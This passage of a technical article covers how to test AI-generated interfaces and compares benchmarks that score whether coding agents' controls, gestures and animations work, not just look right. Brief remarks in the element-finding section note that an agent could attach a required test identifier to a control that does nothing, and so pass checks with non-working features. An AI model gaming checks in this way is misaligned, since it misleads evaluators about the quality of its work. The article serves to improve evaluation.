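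The result can also depend on how the test advances the clock. Playwright's *Clock* distinguishes a command that jumps forward, firing each due timer at most once, from one that runs through the interval and fires each timer as many times as it is due. Suppose the bar shows a countdown from 5, a timer subtracts one each second, and the bar disappears at 0. After a five-second jump, the timer has fired only once, so the countdown is at 4, the bar is still there, and the test rejects a correct program. If the test runs through the five seconds instead, the timer fires five times, the bar disappears, and the program passes.

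The simulated clock works only inside the browser. If a server makes the deletion final after five seconds, the test must either control the server's clock too or wait. XCUITest has a similar limit because it runs outside the app it tests, so the app's developer has to build in a way to change the time.

### Motion and layout

After a deletion, the other rows should take 200 milliseconds to close the gap. A browser that draws 60 frames a second draws about 12 in that time. The test can add a short script to the page that records the position of the next row in every frame:

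```
start recording the top edge of the row below "Buy milk"
delete "Buy milk"
stop recording after 1 second
at least 3 recorded positions lie between the first and the last
the time from first movement to final position is 150-250 ms
```

If each row is 56 pixels high and the next row starts 112 pixels from the top, a row that jumps gives only two values, 112 and 56, while one that slides gives several in between. The recording can miss the start and end of the movement by about one frame each, or 33 milliseconds in total. Accepting durations from 150 to 250 milliseconds allows for this error and a skipped frame. For more complicated movements, researchers compare whole trajectories taken from video.

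This test has to run without the simulated clock. Playwright's list of what the clock replaces includes the function that a page uses to run code in every frame, so pausing the clock would stop the recording script. The list does not include CSS transitions, the browser's built-in way to animate a change in appearance, so the rows would keep moving. On Android, testers who use Espresso often turn off the device's animations to make their tests less flaky, which also removes the movement that this clause requires.

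Layout is easier to measure. The test reads the undo bar's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it, at the two widths where the layout should differ:

```
for width in [599, 600]:
    set the window to this width, load the list, delete "Buy milk"
    box = bounding box of the undo bar
    if width is 599: box fills the width of the page
    if width is 600: box is 320 px wide
                     there is less space to its right than to its left
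                     there is less space below it than above it
```

The test at 600 pixels catches a layout that changes at 768 pixels, and also one that wrongly shows the full-width bar at exactly 600. The clause gives that bar only to screens narrower than 600 pixels, but a rule in CSS, the language used to style web pages, with a maximum width of 600 pixels also applies at exactly 600.

The check uses "the width of the page" to allow for scroll bars. On a desktop computer, a scroll bar may take up 15 of the 599 pixels, so a bar that correctly fills the page would measure 584. Native apps are harder to test this closely because Apple's phone simulators copy particular models, and none is likely to be one pixel narrower than a threshold in the specification.

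### Finding the elements in an unfamiliar app

All of these tests assume that the script can find the row and the undo bar. This is simple when the tester knows the app's code, but harder when several agents build the same app from the same specification and each arranges the page differently.

Dementyev and Turner (2026), in *The Agents on Rails Files*, describe this problem from their work on the Rails benchmark. In its first two stages, agents did small tasks and added single features, and the instructions fixed enough of the code for ordinary unit and integration tests. The third stage includes tasks in which agents build whole applications from product-level instructions. Nobody can write code-level tests for an interface that doesn't exist yet, so the checks have to operate the finished app from outside, through a browser or network requests. They point out that different models, and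 even different sessions, may produce different valid interfaces, because app requests rarely specify every button's label. They want the checks to tolerate these differences.

One solution is to have the agent use agreed test identifiers, which are names in the code that users never see. The instructions might require the agent to label each row "task-row" and the bar "undo-bar", so that the test can find these elements whatever they look like and wherever they are. But the list of identifiers also reminds the agent what the tester will look for. An agent that would have forgotten the undo bar may now include it, and so may score higher than it would if an ordinary user gave it the same specification. The names do not reveal the five seconds or the 320 pixels, and an agent can still attach "undo-bar" to a bar that does nothing.

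Finding elements by their accessibility roles reveals much less to the agent. Screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users, rely on each element having a role, such as button or list item, and often a name, such as "Undo". A test can use the same information without mentioning it to the agent. But names vary, since one agent may write "Undo" and another "Restore", and some elements have no useful role. Playwright's touch guide uses both methods in one test of Google Maps, finding a button by its role and text and the map itself by a test identifier. A to-do list built from generic page elements could work by touch even if a test based on roles couldn't find it. The missing roles would be a serious problem for blind users, but none of the eight clauses covers them.

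The third method is a fixed interface contract, in which the instructions specify the parts of the interface that the tests will use. They might require each task to be a list item, the button to be labeled "Undo", and the page to have a certain address. This method allows the simplest and most reliable tests. It also gives the agent the most information and the least freedom, so the results apply to users who write equally detailed instructions.

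To keep the tests secret from the agent, the tester can instead wait until the app exists and then write a short file that links each term in the tests, such as "undo bar", to an element in that app. The checks stay the same for every app. Writing this file takes some manual work for each app, although an AI tester that reads the screen could do part of it. A tester who cannot find an undo bar must also make sure that it is missing and not just hard to recognize.

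Native apps offer the same choices. XCUITest and Appium can find elements by an accessibility identifier that the developer sets, and Espresso can use an identifier in the app's layout or a description meant for screen readers.

### Breaking a correct app on purpose

Weak checks can pass a faulty program. To test the checks, the tester can take a program that satisfies the specification, introduce one fault at a time, and see whether the checks detect it in each altered program, or mutant. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes this method, called mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s. Dementyev and Turner include mutation testing of the interface among their techniques for evaluating apps whose code they have never seen. Memon and Xie used office programs with deliberate faults for a similar purpose when they evaluated DART.

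For the to-do list, the tester first needs a correct version, which must pass every check. Running the checks on it 50 times would also reveal flaky ones, since any failure is a false alarm. The tester then makes mutants such as these:

| Deliberate fault | Check that should fail |
|---|---|
| Rows delete at 50% of their width | The 164-pixel drag |
| Any swipe deletes the row | The 156-pixel drag |
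| The row stays still until the finger lifts | The reading in mid-drag |
| The bar disappears after 3 seconds | The look at 4.9 seconds |
| The bar stays for 8 seconds | The look at 5.1 seconds |
| The Undo button is not connected | Pressing Undo at 4.9 seconds |
| The other rows jump | The positions recorded in each frame |
| The layout changes at 768 pixels | The bar's width at 600 pixels |

If a mutant passes every check, the checks have a gap. If the tester had written only the 164-pixel drag, the program that deletes a row after any swipe would pass, and the tester would need to add a shorter drag. Some mutants pass because the fault is too small for the checks to detect. A program with a threshold of 162 pixels behaves correctly at both 156 and 164. The two drags can establish only that the threshold lies between 39% and 41% of the row's width, and the tester has to decide whether that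 is close enough.

It also helps to note which checks each fault affects. If disabling the swipe makes the undo checks fail, those checks probably use the swipe to delete their task, and the tester can fix them before they distort scores.

Mutants test only whether the checks catch faults. To test for false alarms, the tester needs a second correct program that differs from the first wherever the specification allows. It might use pointer events instead of touch events, put a margin around the undo bar at desktop width, and make the bar fade out. A check that fails on this program is probably too strict.

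### When a check rejects a good design

Precise checks can penalise agents for a different design that works just as well. The usual remedy is to check only what the specification requires. According to Ruby on Rails (2026), the hidden tests in its benchmark examine behaviour rather than implementation, so an unconventional solution passes if it works.

The tests of the undo bar's position follow this rule. The clause puts the bar at the bottom right but doesn't specify a margin, so the test only compares the space on each side. A bar in the corner or 16 pixels away from it passes, while a centred bar fails. Similarly, the motion test requires the rows to pass through intermediate positions but doesn't fix where they should be after 100 milliseconds, because the specification doesn't state whether they move at a steady speed. By contrast, the iPhone-app benchmark by Tian and colleagues required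 a change to affect at least five files, a property no user could see.

It is easy to accidentally write tests for requirements that aren't in the specification. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, two of the 15 sets of tests based on random inputs rejected the reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII. The specification ruled out only invalid characters, so the reference program was correct to read IIII as four. A model that writes interface tests could just as easily require a confirmation message after a deletion because many apps have one, even if the specification doesn't ask for it.

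Tolerances are harder to justify from the specification, which gives 200 milliseconds but no allowed deviation. Part of the tolerance can cover measurement error, such as the 33 milliseconds that the frame recording may miss. The rest is a judgement about what users would notice, and the tester should record it with the clause so that others can dispute it.

A tight tolerance can add a requirement that is not in the specification, as the swipe test shows. Many gesture libraries ignore the first few pixels of movement so that a tap with an unsteady finger does not count as a drag. If a library ignores the first 10 pixels, a 164-pixel drag moves the row only 154 pixels, and the row springs back. This is a fault if the 40% refers to the finger's movement but not if it refers to the row's, and the clause is unclear on this point. The tester can ask whoever wrote the specification, or use drags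 of 140 and 180 pixels, which give the right result under either reading but would no longer catch a threshold of 43%.

If a specification says that users delete a task by swiping, an agent that replaces the swipe with a bin icon should fail the check, even if the icon is the better design. But a test that requires swiping is wrong if the specification requires only some way to delete a task.

Mistakes in the specification carry over into the checks. To test this, Haeri and Ghelichi removed their rules about invalid input. The tests then detected 6 of the 30 faulty functions instead of all 30, though the remaining tests were still correct. When they instead added a rule that treated a fault as correct behavior, the tests still detected all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests now had the wrong expected result.

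Tests that keep to the specification also leave unspecified behaviour unchecked, however important it is. Haeri and Ghelichi accept this and advise anyone who wants to test such behaviour to write the rule first. The to-do list specification, for example, does not cover what happens when a user closes the page two seconds after deleting a task. A tester who thinks the task should still be there the next time the list opens can propose a ninth clause, which the agent would then receive before starting work.

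## Controls that are drawn but do not respond

The first benchmarks for generated interfaces scored only appearance. Design2Code (2024) gave models screenshots of 484 real webpages and measured how closely the rebuilt pages resembled them. Interaction2Code (2024) gave models screenshots from before and after a single interaction and tested whether the generated page made the same change. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun et al., 2026) traces the later shift to pages that a tester can operate. *IWR-Bench* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) had models rebuild webpages from videos of people using them, then repeated the recorded actions on the copies. The best model, GPT-5, scored 64.25 out of 100 for appearance, but only 24.39% of the actions worked. By 2026, researchers were testing whole applications with many pages and a database.

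### How VISTA finds and tests a control

Guo and colleagues revised *VISTA*, their benchmark of applications built from Figma designs, in September 2026. Its ten Web applications, such as a job board and a chat service, have 126 pages in total, and its eight Android apps, such as a recipe app and a personal finance app, have 576 screens. They contain 8,487 hand-marked components, 3,253 on the Web and 5,234 on Android. For each application, the agent has to build and launch an interface, a server and a database without human help.

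For every page, the agent receives an image of the design, a file giving the position and nesting of its elements, and a written description of what the elements do. For Android apps, it also gets a map of the links between screens and separate images of the buttons and icons. The description assigns test identifiers to a few elements, typically four to six per Web page, and the agent must copy these identifiers exactly.

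The agent must also provide an address for each Web page, or a link to each Android screen, so that the evaluator can open it directly. The evaluator then looks for an element that matches each marked component in position, type and, if there is one, identifier. The quality of the match gives a localization score, L, between 0 and 1.

Next, the evaluator runs a probe suited to the component, such as typing into a text field, flipping a switch, clicking a button that should open a dialog, or following a link and checking what appears. The probe produces a behaviour score, B, also between 0 and 1, with partial credit for weaker evidence that the component works. This is stricter than Dai and colleagues' probe, which accepted any change in the page's structure.

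Among the marked components, the main score covers navigation, text input, toggles, and clicks with a defined result, but not decorative elements or clicks whose purpose the annotators could not determine. If an application does not launch or the evaluator cannot reach a page, every affected component gets zero for both localization and behaviour.

### The joint score

The joint score, S, is the mean of localization times behaviour over the n components that count:

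S = (L₁B₁ + L₂B₂ + … + LₙBₙ) / n

On Android, n excludes components for which the probe could not reach a verdict. Suppose a page has these four controls:

| Control | L | B | L × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save button, in the right place and working | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Filter button, in the right place but dead | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search box, slightly out of place but working | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Menu, further out of place and partly working | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

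The filter button is perfectly positioned but does not respond, so its product is 0. The products add up to 2.1, so the joint score is 2.1 / 4 = 0.525.

The joint score depends on which controls fail as well as how many. Mean localization here is 0.85 and mean behaviour is 0.625. If the same four behaviour scores belonged to different controls, both means would stay the same, but the joint score could range from 0.475 to 0.6. It is highest when the best-placed controls are also the ones that work. A joint score of 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that half the controls are perfect and the other half do not respond, or that every control scores about 0.71 on both measures.

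### Results for 14 systems

Guo and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Harness | Web L | Web B | Web S | Android L | Android B | Android S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.367 | 0.402 | 0.270 |
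| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.487 | 0.395 | 0.424 | 0.282 |
| Grok 4.5 | Cursor | 0.670 | 0.590 | 0.491 | 0.418 | 0.353 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.738 | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.377 | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek CLI | 0.714 | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.401 | 0.275 | 0.219 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.448 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.192 |
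| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.656 | 0.478 | 0.410 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 0.125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.586 | 0.517 | 0.412 | 0.265 | 0.205 | 0.115 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Code | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.409 | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 0.570 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.198 | 0.072 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 0.581 | 0.482 | 0.387 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Copilot | 0.409 | 0.418 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.137 | 0.055 |

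Grok 4.6 had the best joint score on the Web (0.553), and GPT-6 Astra had the best on Android (0.378). These were the newest models compared, so the results do not cover anything released after September 2026. Each score also depends on the harness as well as the model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved over four successive versions of Claude Code.

On the Web, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour (making controls work) than on localization (placing them). The exception, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, had the lowest scores on both. The averages were 0.642 for localization and 0.543 for behaviour. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on localization but tenth on behaviour.

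The instructions may account for part of this difference. They ask for a working application, but they also tell Web agents that visual reproduction determines their grade. Agents must complete eight checks before finishing, including starting the application, logging in and looking for missing page elements, but none requires them to try every control.

The pattern is weaker on Android, where five systems scored higher on behaviour than on localization and the averages were 0.33 and 0.29. Many Android deliveries failed before anyone could press a button. Of those whose server was evaluated, 2.9% had an empty folder in place of the file that sets up the database. Others had incomplete database tables or screens that would not open. The Android apps are also larger, averaging 72 screens against 12.6 pages on the Web.

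GPT-6 Astra leads on Android mostly because the placement of its working controls matched the design more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher behaviour score, 0.424 against 0.398. But dividing the joint score by the behaviour score gives the average localization of the controls, weighted by how well they work, and this is 0.95 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for Opus 4.8.

In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the scored Web deliveries had at least one control that did not respond to its probe. This figure is a poor measure of how many controls were unresponsive, because the average Web application has about 325 marked components. If an audit probed 200 of them and each had an independent 1% chance of being unresponsive, 87% of applications would still contain at least one unresponsive control. The average behaviour score of 0.543 better indicates the size of the problem. Joint scores were below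 0.2 for 13.6% of deliveries.

### Do people agree with the scores?

To check the localization score, three people rated how well 118 pages from 40 generated Web applications matched their designs, on a scale from one to five, without knowing which system had built each page. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the localization score was 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 95% confidence interval is 0.36 to 0.86, so the agreement could be modest or strong. The correlation with the joint score was lower, at 0.43, as one would expect because the raters judged only appearance.

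Guo and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are overall, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.04. One reason is that agents use their own placeholder photographs, which change an image greatly without affecting the layout. However, this comparison covered only 20 applications, and the interval, from −0.49 to 0.58, is too wide to rule out a useful correlation.

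For the behaviour score, three raters looked at screenshots taken before and after the evaluator probed 24 controls. An early version of the evaluator judged navigation by whether the web address changed, and it agreed with the raters only 50% of the time. Many modern sites are single-page applications, which replace the content on the screen without loading a new page. Some of them leave the address unchanged, so the evaluator marked their working links as failures. It also marked broken links as working when the address changed but the site showed a fallback page, such as an error message.

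The researchers switched to judging navigation by whether the expected content appeared, and agreement rose to 88% (21 of 24 controls). With so few controls, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 69% to 96%. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned unusual values in text fields. The researchers seem to have tested the new rule on the same inspection that prompted it, which would make 88% somewhat optimistic. Both studies used Web applications, so they don't directly support the Android scores.

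### Testing navigation in copies of real apps

*Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced MobileForge, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing phone apps from screenshots. It has 29 apps, including WhatsApp, Airbnb and Notion, with 309 screens. The agent also receives a text description of the app's main tabs and of how its other screens connect, for example that tapping the search icon on one screen opens another. The agent builds the copy as a website using React, a common toolkit for web interfaces. The tests run the copy in a browser window the size of an iPhone X, so the benchmark doesn't test native phone software.

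Of the 701 test cases, 392 select a tab, 189 use a control that should open a related screen, and 120 check only that a page exists. Each test starts by opening the relevant page directly, so one broken tab doesn't make other tests fail. A test passes if the browser reaches the expected address or, for panels that open without changing the address, if the page content changes.

Wu and colleagues ran six models once on each app, all in the same harness. When a project didn't compile, the harness returned the errors to the agent, and in the end all 174 projects compiled. They differed much more in navigation:

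| Model | Navigation tests passed | Appearance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 2.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 2.00 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 1.60 |

The pass rates slightly overstate how well the apps work. The 120 page-existence tests make up 17% of the total and require no click, so an app with every page but no working controls would still score 17%. Difficulty also varied widely between apps. All six copies of Khan Academy, which has five screens, passed every test. The copies of Klook, a travel app with 21 screens, passed 48% on average, and those of Medium, which has ten screens, passed 45%.

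The researchers examined 64 failed tests of tabs and navigation between screens by hand. In 48.4% of them, the control was visible and in the right place, but clicking it had no effect. In another 32.8%, the control was missing or something covered it. The app opened the wrong page in 10.9%, and the starting page was blank in 7.8%. Because the sample is small, the true share of failures caused by unresponsive controls could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 60%.

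When the stronger models failed, they more often drew a control that did not respond. This happened in nine of 12 sampled failures by Claude Opus 4.6 and six of eight by GPT-5. GPT-5 Mini instead left out or hid the control in six of its nine. A stronger model may therefore produce fewer faults overall, but a larger share of them will not show in a screenshot.

### Comparing the two benchmarks

| | VISTA | MobileForge |
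|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | Design images, structure files and descriptions | Screenshots and a description of how screens connect |
| Agent builds | Web applications and installable Android apps, with a server and database | React websites at phone size |
| Tests cover | Text fields, toggles, buttons and navigation | Navigation |
| Navigation succeeds if | The expected content appears | The address matches, or the content changes where the address should not |
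| Position of controls | Part of the joint score | Part of a separate appearance score |
| Partial credit for behaviour | Yes | No |
| Systems tested | 14 combinations of model and harness, three runs per task | Six models in one harness, one run per app |

A 92% pass rate in MobileForge doesn't show that its agents built better software than agents with a joint score of 0.553 in VISTA, because VISTA takes marks off for a working control in the wrong place and includes many controls that do more than open a page. MobileForge is better for comparing models, because all six used the same harness. VISTA is closer to how people use agents, since most of its models ran in commercial products such as Codex and Cursor.

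MobileForge's use of web addresses may be a weakness, because that method matched human judgement poorly in VISTA. The problem may matter less in MobileForge because all its projects start from the same template and have a separate address for each page. Wu and colleagues examined failed tests by hand, which can reveal working controls that the test wrongly failed. This check would miss tests that passed because the address changed even though the page showed the wrong content.

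Both benchmarks open each page directly, so neither measures how often a user could complete a whole task. An earlier benchmark by an overlapping team, *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), does measure this. Models rebuilt 103 webpages from sequences of screenshots, and an AI agent then attempted a task of about eight or nine actions on each copy. On GPT-5's pages, the agent completed 56% of the actions but only 31% of the tasks.

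When GPT-5 also received a written list of the actions that its pages had to support, these figures rose to 79% and 60%. Five of the six models completed more tasks with the list, and the sixth did no better. Some of the failures in screenshot-only tests therefore come from missing information. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise gave models only screenshots, in this case of 95 applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on appearance with 73.2 out of 100 but scored 8.1 for interaction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on interaction with 36.8. These results confirm that close visual resemblance is a poor guide to behaviour, but they do not measure the specification-implementation gap, because the models received no description of how the applications should behave.

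The two studies by the overlapping teams also differ on how common dead controls are. In the study of 103 webpages, a program sorted 959 failures using written explanations from the model that compared the actions. It classed 45.4% as missing elements and only 2.1% as controls that were visible but did nothing. Much of the difference may come from the categories, since "missing element" included cases where the AI agent could not find the code behind a control, and another 26.7% of failures fell under "other". The MobileForge figure comes from people looking at the screens, which is a more direct way to tell a dead control from a missing one, but it covers only 64 cases.

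### What is known about gestures

These benchmarks provide very little evidence about swipes, drags or long presses. Of the 3,253 Web components that Guo and colleagues marked, only one uses scrolling. Navigation makes up 61.1% of the Android components. MobileForge's interactive tests select tabs or use controls such as a search icon. The seven kinds of interaction in *UI2App* include toggles, lists and form checks but no gestures. *Video2Code* (2026), which rebuilds pages from video, tests them by clicking, typing, choosing from menus and scrolling.

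No published benchmark appears to measure how often generated applications respond correctly to swipes, drags or long presses. In their survey of research up to January 2026, Zhao and colleagues also report that existing evaluations of generated mobile apps do not verify gesture handling. The closest evidence is indirect or anecdotal. The iPhone-app benchmark described earlier includes gesture tasks, but its tests only inspect the code. When agents rebuilt the notebook tool mage, none fully reproduced its dragging, but that is one feature of one program.

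Failure rates for scrolling are a poor substitute for failure rates for swiping, because a browser scrolls any page that is too long for the window, usually without any code from the model. A swipe that deletes a row needs code to follow the finger, measure the distance and decide what happens when the finger lifts. Wu, Dong and colleagues count failures by type of action. They describe these as the first failure in each test, but they report 4,220 of them in at most 1,236 tests. The counts seem to cover every failed action, since they fit the overall failure rate of about 37%. If so, scrolling failed about 32% of the time and clicking about 39%. Agents probably get a swipe to delete wrong more often than a click, though nobody has measured by how much.

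The version of the to-do list that has a bin icon but lacks the required swipe could still score well in VISTA if the annotators had marked only the controls visible in a design image, as it could with simpler probes.

Methods for testing directly whether controls respond already exist. *GhostUI* (2026) describes a system that tries taps, double taps, long presses, swipes, scrolls and pinches on elements of mobile apps and compares the interface before and after each gesture. For long presses and pinches, it also records the screen during the gesture, because a label may appear only while the finger is down. Pinching to zoom can enlarge an image without changing the app's list of elements, so the system also compares pixels. A benchmark could run the same procedure on generated apps and compare the results with their specifications.

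AI agents often fail to perform gestures reliably, so if one tested a generated app, its own mistakes could look like faults in the app. In *Back to Basics* (2026), ten web agents completed only 12.4% of drag and gesture tasks, compared with 38.0% in the next-weakest category. There were only 17 such tasks, 11 with sliders and six with signatures. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or immediately afterwards. *SwipeGen* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 382 swipes in 16 mobile apps, but it tests whether an agent can perform the swipe, not whether the app responds correctly.

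A control can also respond correctly to one gesture and fail on others. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes FlowWeave, a web project in which users drag boxes around a canvas. Dragging works until the user releases the mouse over the panel on the right, and then the box keeps following the cursor. The box also lags behind the cursor when the option to snap boxes into position is on. A probe that dragged one box a short way across the canvas, with snapping off, would reveal neither fault.

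## Layout, motion and timing in generated interfaces

A control can work but move at the wrong speed, or put its result in the wrong place on a narrow screen. When a user deletes a task from the to-do list, the row below it moves up from 112 to 56 pixels below the top of the screen. The table shows the row's position in four versions of the program. A tester who compared only the first and last images could not tell the versions apart.

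| Version | At deletion | After 100 ms | After 200 ms | After 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady movement for 200 ms | 112 | 84 | 56 | 56 |
| Fast start, slowing to a stop at 200 ms | 112 | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Steady movement for 300 ms | 112 | 93 | 75 | 56 |
| Wait of 100 ms, then steady movement for 200 ms | 112 | 112 | 84 | 56 |

MDN's *Using CSS transitions*, a guide for web developers, describes the three settings behind these differences. Duration is how long the change lasts, which is 300 milliseconds in the third version and 200 in the others. Delay is the wait before the change starts, as in the fourth version. Easing is how the speed varies during the change, and it distinguishes the second version from the first. When several elements move, their sequence also matters. The rows below the deleted task could all close up together or one after another.

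### A video as the specification

Designers often show an animation instead of describing it in numbers. *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work from such a demonstration. The model receives a video of a real webpage, along with the page's images, icons and embedded videos, and has to write one HTML file that looks and moves like the original. It has to infer durations, delays and easing from the video alone.

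The 124 pages come from Awwwards, a showcase for web design. They contain 33 types of animation, from text that fades in to cards that flip over, and 91.9% of the pages combine several types. The videos last 2 to 15 seconds and show only animation that plays automatically as the page loads. The benchmark would therefore not cover the animation of a row closing the gap after a user deletes a task.

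*Animation2Code* (Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of isolated animations, collected 1,069 short examples from the code-sharing site CodePen and tested models on 214 of them. The best models' code ran every time, and appearance scores reached 0.84 out of 1, but no model scored above 0.32 for motion. The researchers cropped each animation out of its page before scoring, so putting it in the wrong place did not lower a model's score. *AnimWeb-Bench* scores whole pages, which average 1,196 HTML tags, compared with 71 in the *Animation2Code* examples.

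### How the benchmark compares two videos

The comparison begins by finding keyframes, the moments when the page has settled. For each frame of the original video, a program compares the picture 0.2 seconds earlier with the picture 0.2 seconds later. A large difference means something is changing. Once the difference falls back to almost nothing, the program marks a keyframe. The stretch between two keyframes becomes an animation segment.

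The program then looks for the same moments in the video of the generated page. It bases 85% of each frame's score on resemblance to the keyframe and 15% on the frame's position in the video, and it keeps the matches in their original order. Each pair of matching keyframes gets four scores for static appearance, covering structure, text, colour and overall resemblance (measured with CLIP). The segments between keyframes get four scores for animation.

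Within a segment, a detector draws a box around every component, such as a heading or a photograph, in every frame. The program links these boxes from one frame to the next to form the component's trajectory. At each moment, six numbers describe the component's state:

z = [x, y, w, h, ẋ, ẏ]

Here x and y are the coordinates of the box's centre, w and h are its width and height, and ẋ and ẏ are its horizontal and vertical velocity. The program measures positions and sizes as fractions of the frame and estimates velocity from the change in position between adjacent frames.

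After pairing each component with its counterpart in the other video, the program compares their states:

- Position: P = 1 − d/√2, where d is the distance between the two centres.
- Size: S = √(width ratio × height ratio), where each ratio is the smaller value divided by the larger.
- Velocity: V = ½ (cos θ + slower speed / faster speed), where θ is the angle between the two directions of movement. A negative result counts as 0. If both components are still, V is 1; if only one is, V is 0.
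- Appearance: the CLIP similarity of the two boxes' contents.

Suppose that in the original, a photograph slides across 40% of the frame's width in one second at a steady speed. In the copy, it follows the same path but arrives after half a second and then stays still.

| Period | Position | Size | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-second | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second half-second | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
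| Average | 0.93 | 1 | 0.375 |

In the first half-second the directions agree, so cos θ is 1, but the original moves at half the speed of the copy, which gives ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. In the second half-second, only the original moves. The photograph ends up in the right place, and the fault barely lowers the position score. The velocity formula also under-penalizes some faults. A photograph that moved at the right speed but at right angles to the original would still score 0.5.

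The program scores a whole segment by adding up the scores of the matched pairs and dividing by the number of distinct components across the two videos. If each video has ten components and six match, it divides by 10 + 10 − 6 = 14, so even perfect motion in those six would score only 6/14, or 0.43. A low animation score can therefore come from missing components as well as from bad motion.

### Results for 14 models

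The models in the table wrote each page in a single attempt, without tools. The first two score columns cover still keyframes, and the other four cover animation.

| Model | Structure | Resemblance | Position | Size | Velocity | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
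| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
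| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest on every measure but stayed below 0.46 on all four animation scores. Every model scored lowest on velocity. Missing components cannot explain this, because they lower all four animation scores alike. But the velocity formula is harsher than the position formula, as the sliding photograph showed, so the lower velocity scores don't establish that speed is harder to reproduce than position.

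Every model's animation scores are below its static scores, but Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the two groups use different formulas and are not directly comparable. They give two other reasons to think that motion is harder.

The animation scores depend on the kind of motion. Across the 14 models, the average position score was 0.43 on pages where elements only appear or fade in and 0.29 on pages where elements travel or rotate. Velocity scores were also lower on the second group (0.19, compared with 0.33), while scores for structure in the still frames were nearly the same (0.46 and 0.48). The scoring method may account for some of the difference in velocity scores, since a component that stays still in both videos automatically gets full marks.

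The other reason comes from human judgements. Five people with web-development experience compared pages by eight of the models with pages by Qwen3.8 Max, on 50 designs, without knowing which model had made each page. Their majority votes decided 400 comparisons on appearance and 400 on animation. GPT-6 Astra won 94% of its comparisons on appearance and 92% on animation. All eight models won less often and tied more often on animation than on appearance. The ties could mean that both pages moved badly, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or that people find motion harder to judge. In the study by Ji and colleagues, raters agreed less about motion (0.73, where 1 is full agreement) than about appearance (0.81).

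The rank correlations between the eight scores and these votes ranged from 0.67, for velocity, to 0.74. This supports using the scores to decide which of two pages is the better copy. It is weaker evidence that the velocity score measures speed in particular, because models that do better on one score tend to do better on the others.

On one portfolio page, four photographs fade in one after another without moving. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's copy, all four slide up from below at the same time. GLM 5.3 Flash's copy of the page omits the loading screen and the layers of colour that sweep it away.

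### Coding agents that watch their own pages

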